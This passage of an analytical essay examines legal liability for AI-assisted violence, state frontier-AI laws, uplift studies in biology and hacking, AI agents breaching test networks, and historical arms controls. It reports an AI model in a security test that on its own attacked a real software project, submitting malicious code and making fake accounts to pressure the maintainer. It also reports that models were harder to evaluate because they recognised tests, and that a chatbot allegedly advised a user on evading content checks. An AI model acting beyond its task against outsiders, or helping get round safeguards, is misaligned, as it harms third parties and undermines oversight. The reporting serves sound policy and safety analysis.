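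The Court relied on this decision when it rejected Mexico's claim two years later. So the law of aiding and abetting treats rifles and social networks much alike, and a rifle would also pass the Betamax test, since most rifle owners never shoot anyone. A victim who can't show that a social media company joined in a crime may at least try to show that it was careless, but the 2005 Act usually bars the same claim against a gun maker.

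Lawyers expect the copyright ruling to help AI companies. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) predicts "profound implications" for them, and Mann can imagine the ruling coming up in disputes over AI systems not designed to misbehave. But the ruling interprets copyright law and doesn't bind a court hearing a suit over a shooting.

The Istanbul decision is more relevant, though its facts differ from those of a typical AI case. The social media companies passed on other people's words, mostly without looking at them, and the plaintiffs didn't claim that the companies had advised ISIS, whereas a chatbot writes its own answers. The Court also said that a plaintiff with weak evidence of either knowledge or assistance needs stronger evidence of the other. A plan written for a particular attacker is more substantial help than a video-sharing site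 open to everyone, so a victim might need less proof of what the AI company knew. But it is unsettled whether a company "knows" something that only its software has processed.

### What the state AI laws require

Legislators have had to decide how much a developer must contribute to a catastrophe before the law applies. California's first attempt, *SB 1047*, would have prohibited developers from releasing a very large model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would "cause or materially enable a critical harm". According to Inside Global Tech, such harms included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The word "enable" clearly covered models that help a human attacker. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

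Its replacement, SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's activities with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. This excludes harm that accumulates across many incidents. The harm can come from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, where a person still has to carry out the attack. It can also come from a model that, without meaningful human involvement, commits a cyberattack or does something that would be murder or theft if a human did it.

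"Materially contribute" sounds weaker than "cause" and perhaps a little weaker than "enable", since one can contribute to something that would have happened anyway. Both California texts, however, disregard some information that people could have found elsewhere. They draw the line in different places:

- SB 1047 excluded harm from information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from other sources. As the LessWrong post *my takes on sb 1047* noticed, a developer could still be in trouble for passing on something public that only specialists would know how to find.
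- SB 53 excludes information that is already public in much the same form, as long as the other source isn't itself a foundation model (a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks), according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. It has dropped the ordinary person.

The second version makes it easier for a developer to argue that its model added nothing to what a library already offered. But it doesn't let the developer make the same argument about a rival's chatbot. Otherwise, as soon as two AI companies were equally careless, every AI company could argue that another would have supplied the same thing.

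A separate clause in New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, attributed harm by an "intervening human actor" to the developer only if three conditions were met. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct had to be foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and the harm had to be reasonably preventable through better design or security. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls this a narrower standard than California's. It is close to the ordinary law of proximate cause but harder for victims to meet, because a crime can be foreseeable without being probable. If an AI model helped one user in ten million to release a virus, the developer could truthfully say that the attack was not a probable consequence of anything it did for any one user.

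That clause never came into force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on a rewrite with legislators. They then adopted much of SB 53's language and apparently dropped the clause, along with the old definition of critical harm. From January 2027 the Act will require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, is similar but adds annual independent audits from 2028. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster calls these audits the first of their kind.

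These laws mostly require disclosure. SB 53 makes developers publish their safety frameworks, share assessments of catastrophic risk with the state, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Breaking those rules carries civil penalties of up to $1 million (BillTrack50, 2025). A developer that published a sound framework, followed it and reported everything on time could contribute to a thousand deaths without owing a penalty under SB 53. The victims' families would have to sue under ordinary negligence law. If the developer had instead ignored its published framework, that framework would be useful evidence for them.

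The California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The company can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that somebody else was partly at fault. For example, if a customer orders an AI agent to break into a hospital's computers, the agent's developer can argue that the customer was at fault, but not that the agent acted on its own.

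### Suits over violence by chatbot users

Courts are now hearing the first cases about killings by people who had used a chatbot. The largest group concerns Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia where Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people on 10 February 2026, injured dozens more and then killed herself. Victims and their relatives have sued OpenAI in the United States for negligence and for aiding and abetting her, and the province is also a plaintiff, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). In September, 30 new suits over the shooting brought the number of consumer-harm and wrongful-death cases against OpenAI to more than 50, according to Maggie Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (2026).

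In June 2025, OpenAI flagged and banned Van Rootselaar's account after she had repeatedly described gun violence to ChatGPT. Employees discussed telling the police and decided against it. *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, recounts these details, which the Wall Street Journal first reported. She evidently kept using ChatGPT, since OpenAI's court filing describes her complaining about a version from that autumn. Mother Jones later reported that ChatGPT had advised her on how to avoid OpenAI's content checks and make a 3D-printed gun.

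OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suits, and a largely unredacted version of its request became public on 7 December 2026. In it, OpenAI says that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and advised her to seek professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI also says that her use fell by over 90 percent after she complained about the new version and said she would switch to another company's AI. Judge Jacqueline Corley has not yet ruled on the request, but she refused to keep the chat records sealed.

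The refusals make the claim of aiding and abetting difficult. A company whose product refused a user 1,800 times doesn't look much like the pharmacy that offered its best customer discounts on morphine. But the refusals also help the plaintiffs argue negligence, because they suggest that OpenAI's systems repeatedly detected dangerous requests from this user. That claim then depends on whether OpenAI had a duty to do more than refuse the requests and ban the user.

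People generally have no legal duty to protect strangers from a third person, but California's Supreme Court made an exception for psychotherapists in 1976. It ruled that a therapist whose patient threatens serious violence must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. OpenAI argues that it isn't in a therapist's position, and that even a therapist's duty arises only when a patient threatens a readily identifiable person. The difference in scale supports OpenAI. A therapist has perhaps a few dozen patients and meets each of them, while a provider with 100 million users has to rely on filters that flag mostly innocent people. But scale is a less persuasive argument once the company's own employees have read a particular user's messages and debated whether to call the police, because they have already singled out that user and making the call takes little extra effort.

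A court could still hesitate to create a legal duty on these facts. If companies were liable for failing to report a future killer but not for reporting harmless people, they would report far too many people. Limiting the duty to cases that a human reviewer judged to be a credible threat would reduce this danger, but it would also give companies a reason to employ fewer reviewers.

A second group of cases concerns the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The widow of a man who died there says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It has also invoked the constitutional right to free speech, which the widow disputes in a filing (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). In October 2026,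 a woman injured by the gunman filed her own suit (Jessica DeBois, 2026, *Victim of FSU mass shooting sues ChatGPT for role in crime*).

The most direct allegation is in another suit, described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, which claims that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote her a "personalized plan" for murdering him and getting away with it. If a jury believed that, OpenAI could hardly argue that it only carries its users' messages, as a telephone company does. All of these claims are still allegations, and a plaintiff who picks passages from months of conversation can make almost any chatbot appear complicit.

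American law currently gives gun makers more protection than OpenAI from suits over murders committed by their users. A court would normally dismiss a suit accusing Smith & Wesson of ordinary negligence after a murder. OpenAI has no equivalent immunity, so if the killer had used its chatbot, a court hearing the same claim against it would have to decide whether the company had a duty of care and whether the killer's choice broke the chain of causation.

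### Strict liability for AI

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that negligence is too weak a test for the most advanced AI systems and that their developers should be strictly liable instead. To prove negligence, a victim must identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. But nobody yet knows how to make these systems reliably safe, so a developer could take every known precaution, cause a disaster and owe nothing. If it had to pay regardless, it would have a reason to look for precautions that no judge or regulator has thought of, or to delay release until it found some. Weil proposes that courts or legislatures impose strict liability by treating the training and deployment of such systems as abnormally dangerous.

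Even strict liability can't make a company pay more than it owns, and after an existential catastrophe there would be no courts to order payment. Weil proposes collecting some of the money earlier. When an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk the developer took. He would also require developers to carry liability insurance.

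Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a system carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of harm, which is an expected harm of $10 billion. A developer worth $100 billion can lose at most that much, so its expected loss from lawsuits is only $100 million, and it can ignore the other $9.9 billion of expected harm. If there is also a 10 percent chance of a small warning incident, punitive damages of $99 billion in that case would add the missing $9.9 billion to the developer's expected loss.

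If the chance of catastrophe is instead 1 in 100,000, the same calculation gives punitive damages of about $1 billion. Experts on AI risk disagree by at least this much, and a jury would have to choose between their estimates after an incident in which the catastrophe did not happen. This is a serious practical objection to punitive damages, but not to the rest of the proposal, because a court can make a developer pay for harm that has already occurred without estimating the risk of extinction.

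Existing law is also an obstacle, because a defendant would argue that AI, with more than a billion users, is in common use, like driving. Weil's supporters can answer that they mean building the most powerful models, which only a few companies do. But a similar argument failed against gun makers. Although few companies manufacture pistols, courts still looked at what happened after the sale.

Economists would point out that a general-purpose technology leads to inventions in many other industries, and that its developer earns little from most of them. A developer that must pay for all of the harm but collects only part of the benefit may hold back systems that would do more good than harm. Governments could offset this by subsidising useful research, which seems fairer than leaving accident victims to bear their own losses. However, a legislature might pass the liability rule without the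 subsidy. This would hurt developers of open-weight models most, since they often earn nothing from the people who download them.

Lawsuits are also slow. The Sandy Hook families waited more than nine years for their settlement, and Remington, the rifle's manufacturer, went bankrupt twice in the meantime. The families received the $73 million because Remington had insurance. That supports Weil's insurance requirement, but insurers can set a sensible price only for risks they have some experience with, and they tend to exclude disasters that could bankrupt them too.

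The proposal also has to account for the attacker's role. Under strict liability, a victim doesn't have to prove carelessness but still has to prove proximate cause. A blasting company is liable when its own explosion breaks a neighbour's window, but it has a much better defence if a thief steals its dynamite and blows up a bank. An AI developer whose model helped Paul could use the same defence. That defence would be weaker if an AI agent had broken into the bank in pursuit of a goal that no user had given it, because the developer couldn't blame a third party.

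## Whether AI helps an attacker or carries out the attack

In July 2026 an AI model tried to get malicious code into a real software project, although nobody had told it to attack that project. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had given it a hacking exercise on a simulated network.

Most of the harm people fear from AI involves a human attacker. Smith and Amodei think AI could take an unskilled attacker most of the way to being able to kill many people, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk. This disagreement is largely about facts, and researchers have begun to test it in biology and in hacking, with very different results.

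### How researchers measure uplift

Let p₀ be an attacker's chance of completing a task with the other means available, and p₁ the chance when the attacker also has AI. Uplift can mean either the ratio p₁/p₀ or the difference p₁ − p₀, and the two can rank the same cases in opposite order. A rise from one in a million to three in a million triples the chance but adds only two successes per million attempts. A rise from 40 to 60 percent multiplies the chance by only 1.5 but adds 200,000 successes per million.

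Measuring p₀ requires a comparison group. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the first studies, in which three small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack. The experimenters concluded that AI would make pandemic agents widely accessible, but they had no group that used the internet alone. RAND then randomly assigned 45 people to use either the internet or the internet plus an AI model, and the plans made with AI did not score significantly higher. OpenAI found no significant uplift among 100 people, half of them with doctorates in biology.

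These studies tested models from 2023 and 2024 and went only as far as a written plan. An attacker must also obtain materials, make the agent and spread it. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. They recommend studying every step of an attack, not only what a model knows about biology.

An invented example shows why the whole chain matters. Suppose that an attack takes six steps and that the attacker has a 50 percent chance at each one. The chance of completing all six is then:

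- Without AI: 0.5⁶ = 1.6%
- If AI raises every step to 70 percent: 0.7⁶ = 11.8%
- If AI raises one step to 95 percent and leaves the rest alone: 0.5⁵ × 0.95 = 3.0%

Moderate help with every step makes an attack 7.5 times as likely to succeed, while near-perfect help with one step slightly less than doubles the chance of success. This gives general-purpose AI an advantage over even the best specialised manual. It also supports Amodei's emphasis on sustained help over any single secret.

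The calculation assumes that the attacker needs every step, gets one try at each, and is no more likely to pass one step after passing another. If the attacker gets three tries at each step, AI raises the overall chance from 45 to 85 percent, a much bigger increase in percentage points but a ratio of only 1.9. If instead talented people pass every step and everyone else fails every step, the chance rises from 50 to 70 percent, a ratio of 1.4.

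The help must also cover the hardest step. Suppose one step is obtaining a closely guarded material, the attacker has a 1 percent chance of doing so, and AI doesn't improve that chance. Even with the other five steps at 70 percent, the attacker succeeds less than once in 500 attempts. Defenders can likewise lower the overall chance by making a single step harder. If AI has raised all six steps to 70 percent and a supplier's checks cut one of them to 10 percent, the overall chance drops from 11.8 to 1.7 percent, almost exactly what it was before AI helped.

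### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested physical work, not only plans. The study recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best AI models of mid-2025, with the safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory, where the only instruction they received was on safety. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

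Four people with AI completed all three (5.2 percent), and so did five people without it (6.6 percent). The difference is not statistically significant.

Too few people in either group succeeded for that result to establish that AI made no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted rates of 27 and 12 percent. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

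Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all the tasks, in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further on average. The researchers divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group completed the step.

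A ratio of 1.4 is the same as a rise from 50 to 70 percent, as in the invented example. If the gains on the three core tasks had multiplied in the same way, people with AI would have been about 2.7 times as likely as the others to finish all three. The estimate was only 1.3. The range around that figure is wide too, but one likely reason it is so low is that AI helped most with the easiest task, growing the cells. In the AI group, 69 percent grew them successfully, compared with 55 percent of the others. For the DNA task, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and the AI group was no more likely to finish it.

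Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the internet was already a good source. The rating also suggests that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Over the eight weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did.

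A real attacker would face problems that the participants didn't, because the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into one project. But the participants could not work on the problem at home or ask anyone for help, and a determined attacker could spend far longer than eight weeks.

The age of the models is a bigger limitation. Much more capable models have appeared since August 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst case. Amodei reported a possible doubling or tripling from about the same time, which is at the high end of the trial's range or slightly above it. That finding led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than its earlier models had.

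Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats the model as having reached the lower of two thresholds, which covers existing chemical and biological weapons. In November the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that the tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump. A company can, out of caution, treat a model as having reached a threshold, so these judgements don't measure how many more novices would succeed.

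In biology, then, AI helps an attacker, but someone still has to do the laboratory work. In the trial, models from mid-2025 made that work only a little easier, so Narayanan and Kapoor were roughly right about those models. The trial can't establish whether they are right about current ones, and we shouldn't assume they are, because modest improvements on each task could multiply into a large one overall, as in the six-step example.

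### Breaking into a simulated company

Hacking requires no laboratory, so an AI agent can in principle carry out an entire attack. AISI tests this with simulated company networks (cyber ranges), in which a model starts with limited access and tries to take over the whole network.

One of them, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three out of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. If the steps were independent, succeeding three times in ten would require a 96 percent chance of success at each step. Increasing that to 99 percent would raise the overall success rate to about 72 percent, so a slight improvement in reliability at each step can greatly increase the chance of completing a long attack.

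The Last Ones was a small, weakly defended network, and its designers had planted a route into it. AISI then spent five months with the security company SpecterOps on a harder network, Zero Energy, which had stronger defences and no planted route. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed, without human help. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

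| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The figures come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), which also reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that his staff had expected the network to withstand the attack for much longer.

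The conditions favoured the models in three ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that there was no security team and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally limit what the models will do for a hacker.

The result is weakest as evidence about companies that watch their networks closely, because a security team might notice an intruder during a 15-hour run and remove it. The setup error makes it harder to say how the models would have done from the proper starting point. With the safeguards switched off, the test is a good guide to what someone could do with a stolen copy or an equally capable open-weight model, but not to what a customer can do with the public version.

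Tests on real software and hardware give more mixed results. The security company Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of its easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14 and 17 percent at each of these levels. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "elite".

OpenAI has rated both Astra models as "Critical", the top level of its scale for hacking ability, and AISI thinks its results support that rating. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches this level if, without human help, it can either find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

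None of these tests measured uplift as the biology trial did, because no person was trying to complete the task. For someone who can't hack at all, p₀ against a network like Zero Energy is close to zero, so a ratio would be meaningless. More importantly, the user's skill may no longer affect the outcome. A novice with the unrestricted model and a few hundred dollars would be about as dangerous to that network as an expert with the same model.

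### Attacks on real organisations

AI agents had already done most of the work in real attacks before these models existed. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic described how a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have found secrets that were in fact public.

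People still chose the targets, so the model was not acting on its own, but it did most of the hacking. The operators had disguised the purpose of the hacking from the model, as Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about context would predict.

Britain's evidence on attacks changed quickly in the autumn of 2026. In September, software companies were repairing flaws at record rates, but experts had not seen a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). This was still the case in early November. On 24 November, the NCSC announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

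Most of those attackers apparently had nothing like GPT-6.2 Astra. They used software that security professionals had written to test their clients' defences, together with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. One of these testing programs, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack that compromised the European Commission. The NCSC added that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses and that their tools gave them no capability a typical attacker lacked.

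On this evidence, AI's main effect so far has been to make attacks cheaper. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly concludes that AI is unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient, and to let them operate on a larger scale. Cheaper attacks can still do great harm. If an attack becomes ten times cheaper, an attacker can target ten times as many organisations for the same money, including small ones that were not worth attacking before.

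However, attacks that use AI can increase without the total number of attacks increasing. Some of these attackers would have broken into the same organisations without AI, just as most of the killers in Rwanda would have taken part without RTLM. The NCSC's announcement doesn't separate the additional victims from those who would have been attacked anyway.

### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same skills as attackers. That was the reasoning behind Project Glasswing, under which Anthropic restricted its Mythos models to selected organisations. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the programme is aimed at defensive work, for which Mythos 5 comes without the safety filters built into the public model, Fable 5.

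Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. He said the volunteers and companies behind Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI "is enabling vulnerabilities to be found and fixed faster than ever". But Horne also warned of an unprecedented rise in attacks, because attackers could now find and use old weaknesses on a scale nobody had imagined.

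Defenders gain more from AI that finds security flaws than from AI that turns them into attacks, because they can repair a flaw without building an attack that uses it. A working attack does still help them decide which flaws to repair first. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview. It found a real jump in the ability to turn flaws into attacks, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding flaws.

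Finding a flaw is also only the first step. Dave Chismon of the NCSC cites the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attacking is a technical problem, and contrasts this with defence. Defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers, so he expects attacks to grow while automated defences struggle to keep up.

Security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 percent of websites use, and reported two critical flaws. PHP's maintainers released emergency repairs on 21 October 2026, but news of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before sites could be repaired. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026). Five days after the repairs came out, attackers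 had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left unprotected, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK.

The defenders won that race, or at least were not far behind after five days. But they had a head start because the people who found the flaws chose to report them. If criminals had run the same audit first, emergency repairs would not have started until somebody noticed the damage.

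AI can also help defend against an attack. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* links to its coverage of how Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, defended itself against an AI attack with the help of GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A network with an alert security team, perhaps with its own AI, would be a harder target than Zero Energy, though AISI has not yet shown how much harder.

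After the Zero Energy results, Peter Haigh wrote in NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of these models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". AI is now more than an enabler in hacking, because once a person has chosen a target, the strongest models can carry out the whole attack on some well-defended networks. That makes them weapons in the broad sense, but not in the narrow sense, because nobody designed them mainly to cause harm and the same ability let researchers find the flaws in PHP. Smith's claim that agents differ from chatbots is therefore much better supported for hacking than for his own example of a homemade virus.

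### Attacks that nobody ordered

Even with a weapon, someone normally has to choose the victim, but nobody did in AISI's July test. The test was a common security training exercise in which the participant has to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI ran it 122 times with several models, and in ten runs a model went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. Constellation Research quotes AISI's count of 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

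In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did then, and had switched off the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models.

Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That rate is high, but it comes from a single exercise, so it can't be applied to the model's work in general.

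Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation to test an obvious defence of the model, that it thought everything was part of the exercise. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. AISI found that telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often.

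So mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation. The researchers found similar behaviour in models from other companies, though it was most pronounced in Mythos 5. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they thought they were being tested. This makes it harder to tell whether they attacked less because they were less inclined to or because they recognised the test.

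The defence works better for some earlier incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, which was false because of a configuration mistake. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other cases as serious. The search suggests that such attacks are rare, but in most of the recorded work a model had little opportunity or reason to attack anyone.

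In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google and Meta also reached real systems during security tests. In most of the cases involving these three companies and Anthropic, the models got in using basic methods.

In these incidents AI acted independently to a limited extent. Mythos 5 chose a victim and a method of attack that no person had given it, so the attack lacked the final human decision that every use of electricity in war has required. But the model was trying to complete an exercise, a goal that came from AISI, whereas the AI that Yudkowsky and Soares fear would pursue its own goals.

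The difference would be little comfort to the maintainer. Companies now routinely give AI agents goals, and the incident suggests that an agent can attack an outsider just to finish its task. But these were security tests with the safeguards off, and the models were already hacking when they went too far, so an agent asked to book flights or tidy a spreadsheet is much less likely to do the same.

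## Where controls have been placed, and where they could be placed for AI

Dwarkesh Patel claims that free societies banned the destructive uses of industrial technology and left industry itself alone. That fits chemical weapons fairly well. It doesn't fit nuclear weapons, because the American government took over the whole technology, and it doesn't fit aerial bombing, because nobody managed to ban it.

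### Chemical weapons and the general purpose criterion

Between 1868 and 1936 the European powers signed treaties on exploding bullets, poison gas, aircraft, submarines and warships. These treaties restricted which weapons militaries could build or how they could use them. As Lamberth and Scharre point out, none was meant to stop the spread of chemistry or the combustion engine.

The early gas bans had gaps. The 1899 ban covered only gas-filled projectiles, not the canisters used at Ypres. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited all use of gas in war, but countries could still stockpile it, and Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that the agreement would stop binding them if any country broke it. A list of forbidden gases written in 1925 would have missed tabun, the first nerve agent, which the German chemist Gerhard Schrader discovered in 1936 while looking for insecticides.

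Two later treaties avoid these gaps with what lawyers call the general purpose criterion, which bans an agent based on its intended purpose and quantity, not its identity. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 prohibits all toxic chemicals, and the ingredients for making them, unless the owner intends them for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and holds types and amounts that fit it.

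Phosgene, for example, caused most of the gas deaths in the First World War, and manufacturers now use it to make plastics. A plastics factory may keep tonnes of it, but an army that loads it into shells breaks the treaty. The quantity test helps catch people who lie about their purpose. A laboratory could plausibly keep a few milligrams of nerve agent to test antidotes, but not a tonne. The rule also covers unlisted substances. The 2018 poisoning of a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, violated the convention even though the attackers used a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that its lists did not yet name.

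Inspectors can't see what a chemical is intended for, so the chemical convention also requires governments to declare their stocks and production of the most worrying chemicals, and an international body checks the declarations. The biological convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme after joining it. Dozens of governments also license exports of chemical weapons ingredients, and began coordinating these controls in the 1980s, after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. So even in Patel's best example, governments combine a ban on the destructive use with checks on who may buy certain ingredients, although, as he says, they left nearly all of the chemical industry in private hands.

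### Nuclear technology

With the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, a free society put an entire technology under state control, including its peaceful uses. The Act gave the American government ownership of all fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear explosion) and of the plants that produced it. It also made a wide range of nuclear information secret from the moment anybody wrote it down, including information about generating power. Companies could not own a reactor until Congress changed the law in 1954, or its fuel until 1964.

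Patel's best reply is that this disrupted very little, because hardly any business used nuclear technology in 1946, whereas more than a billion people already use AI. That is a good reason not to copy the Act, but it doesn't make his historical claim correct.

Controls on nuclear material have worked better than secrecy. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Hatz reports that Toby Ord concluded from this that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory, the key ideas in AI would leak and rivals would stay close behind. Uranium is much easier to contain than ideas, because enriching it requires a large plant and inspectors can account for it by weight.

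In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. Inspections are part of the reason, and so is the protection many countries get from a nuclear-armed ally. According to one work in Hatz's review, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

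### Bombing and encryption

In 1899 governments agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years, and several major powers later refused to renew the agreement. The 1907 Hague Convention prohibited the bombing of "undefended" cities, but its drafters didn't foresee how poorly air defences would cope with bombers. Britain and Germany still tried to spare each other's cities at the start of the Second World War. Then in August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler responded with the Blitz. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that complete bans survive wars better than rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances, partly because a navigation error can't violate a ban on using the weapon at all.

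Encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, was once strictly controlled but later became almost unrestricted. For much of the 1990s, American law classed strong encryption software as a munition. Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program in 1991, and after it spread abroad the government investigated him for about three years under arms export law. The rules covered software but not books, so his supporters printed the program's code in books, shipped them to Europe and scanned the code back into computers.

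US companies could export only weak encryption, typically with 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are about a trillion 40-bit keys and roughly 300 trillion trillion trillion 128-bit keys. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke a 40-bit key in eight days using spare computer time. By 2000 court rulings and executive decisions had removed most of the restrictions, and strong encryption came to protect online banking and shopping. But in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the old export-grade keys.

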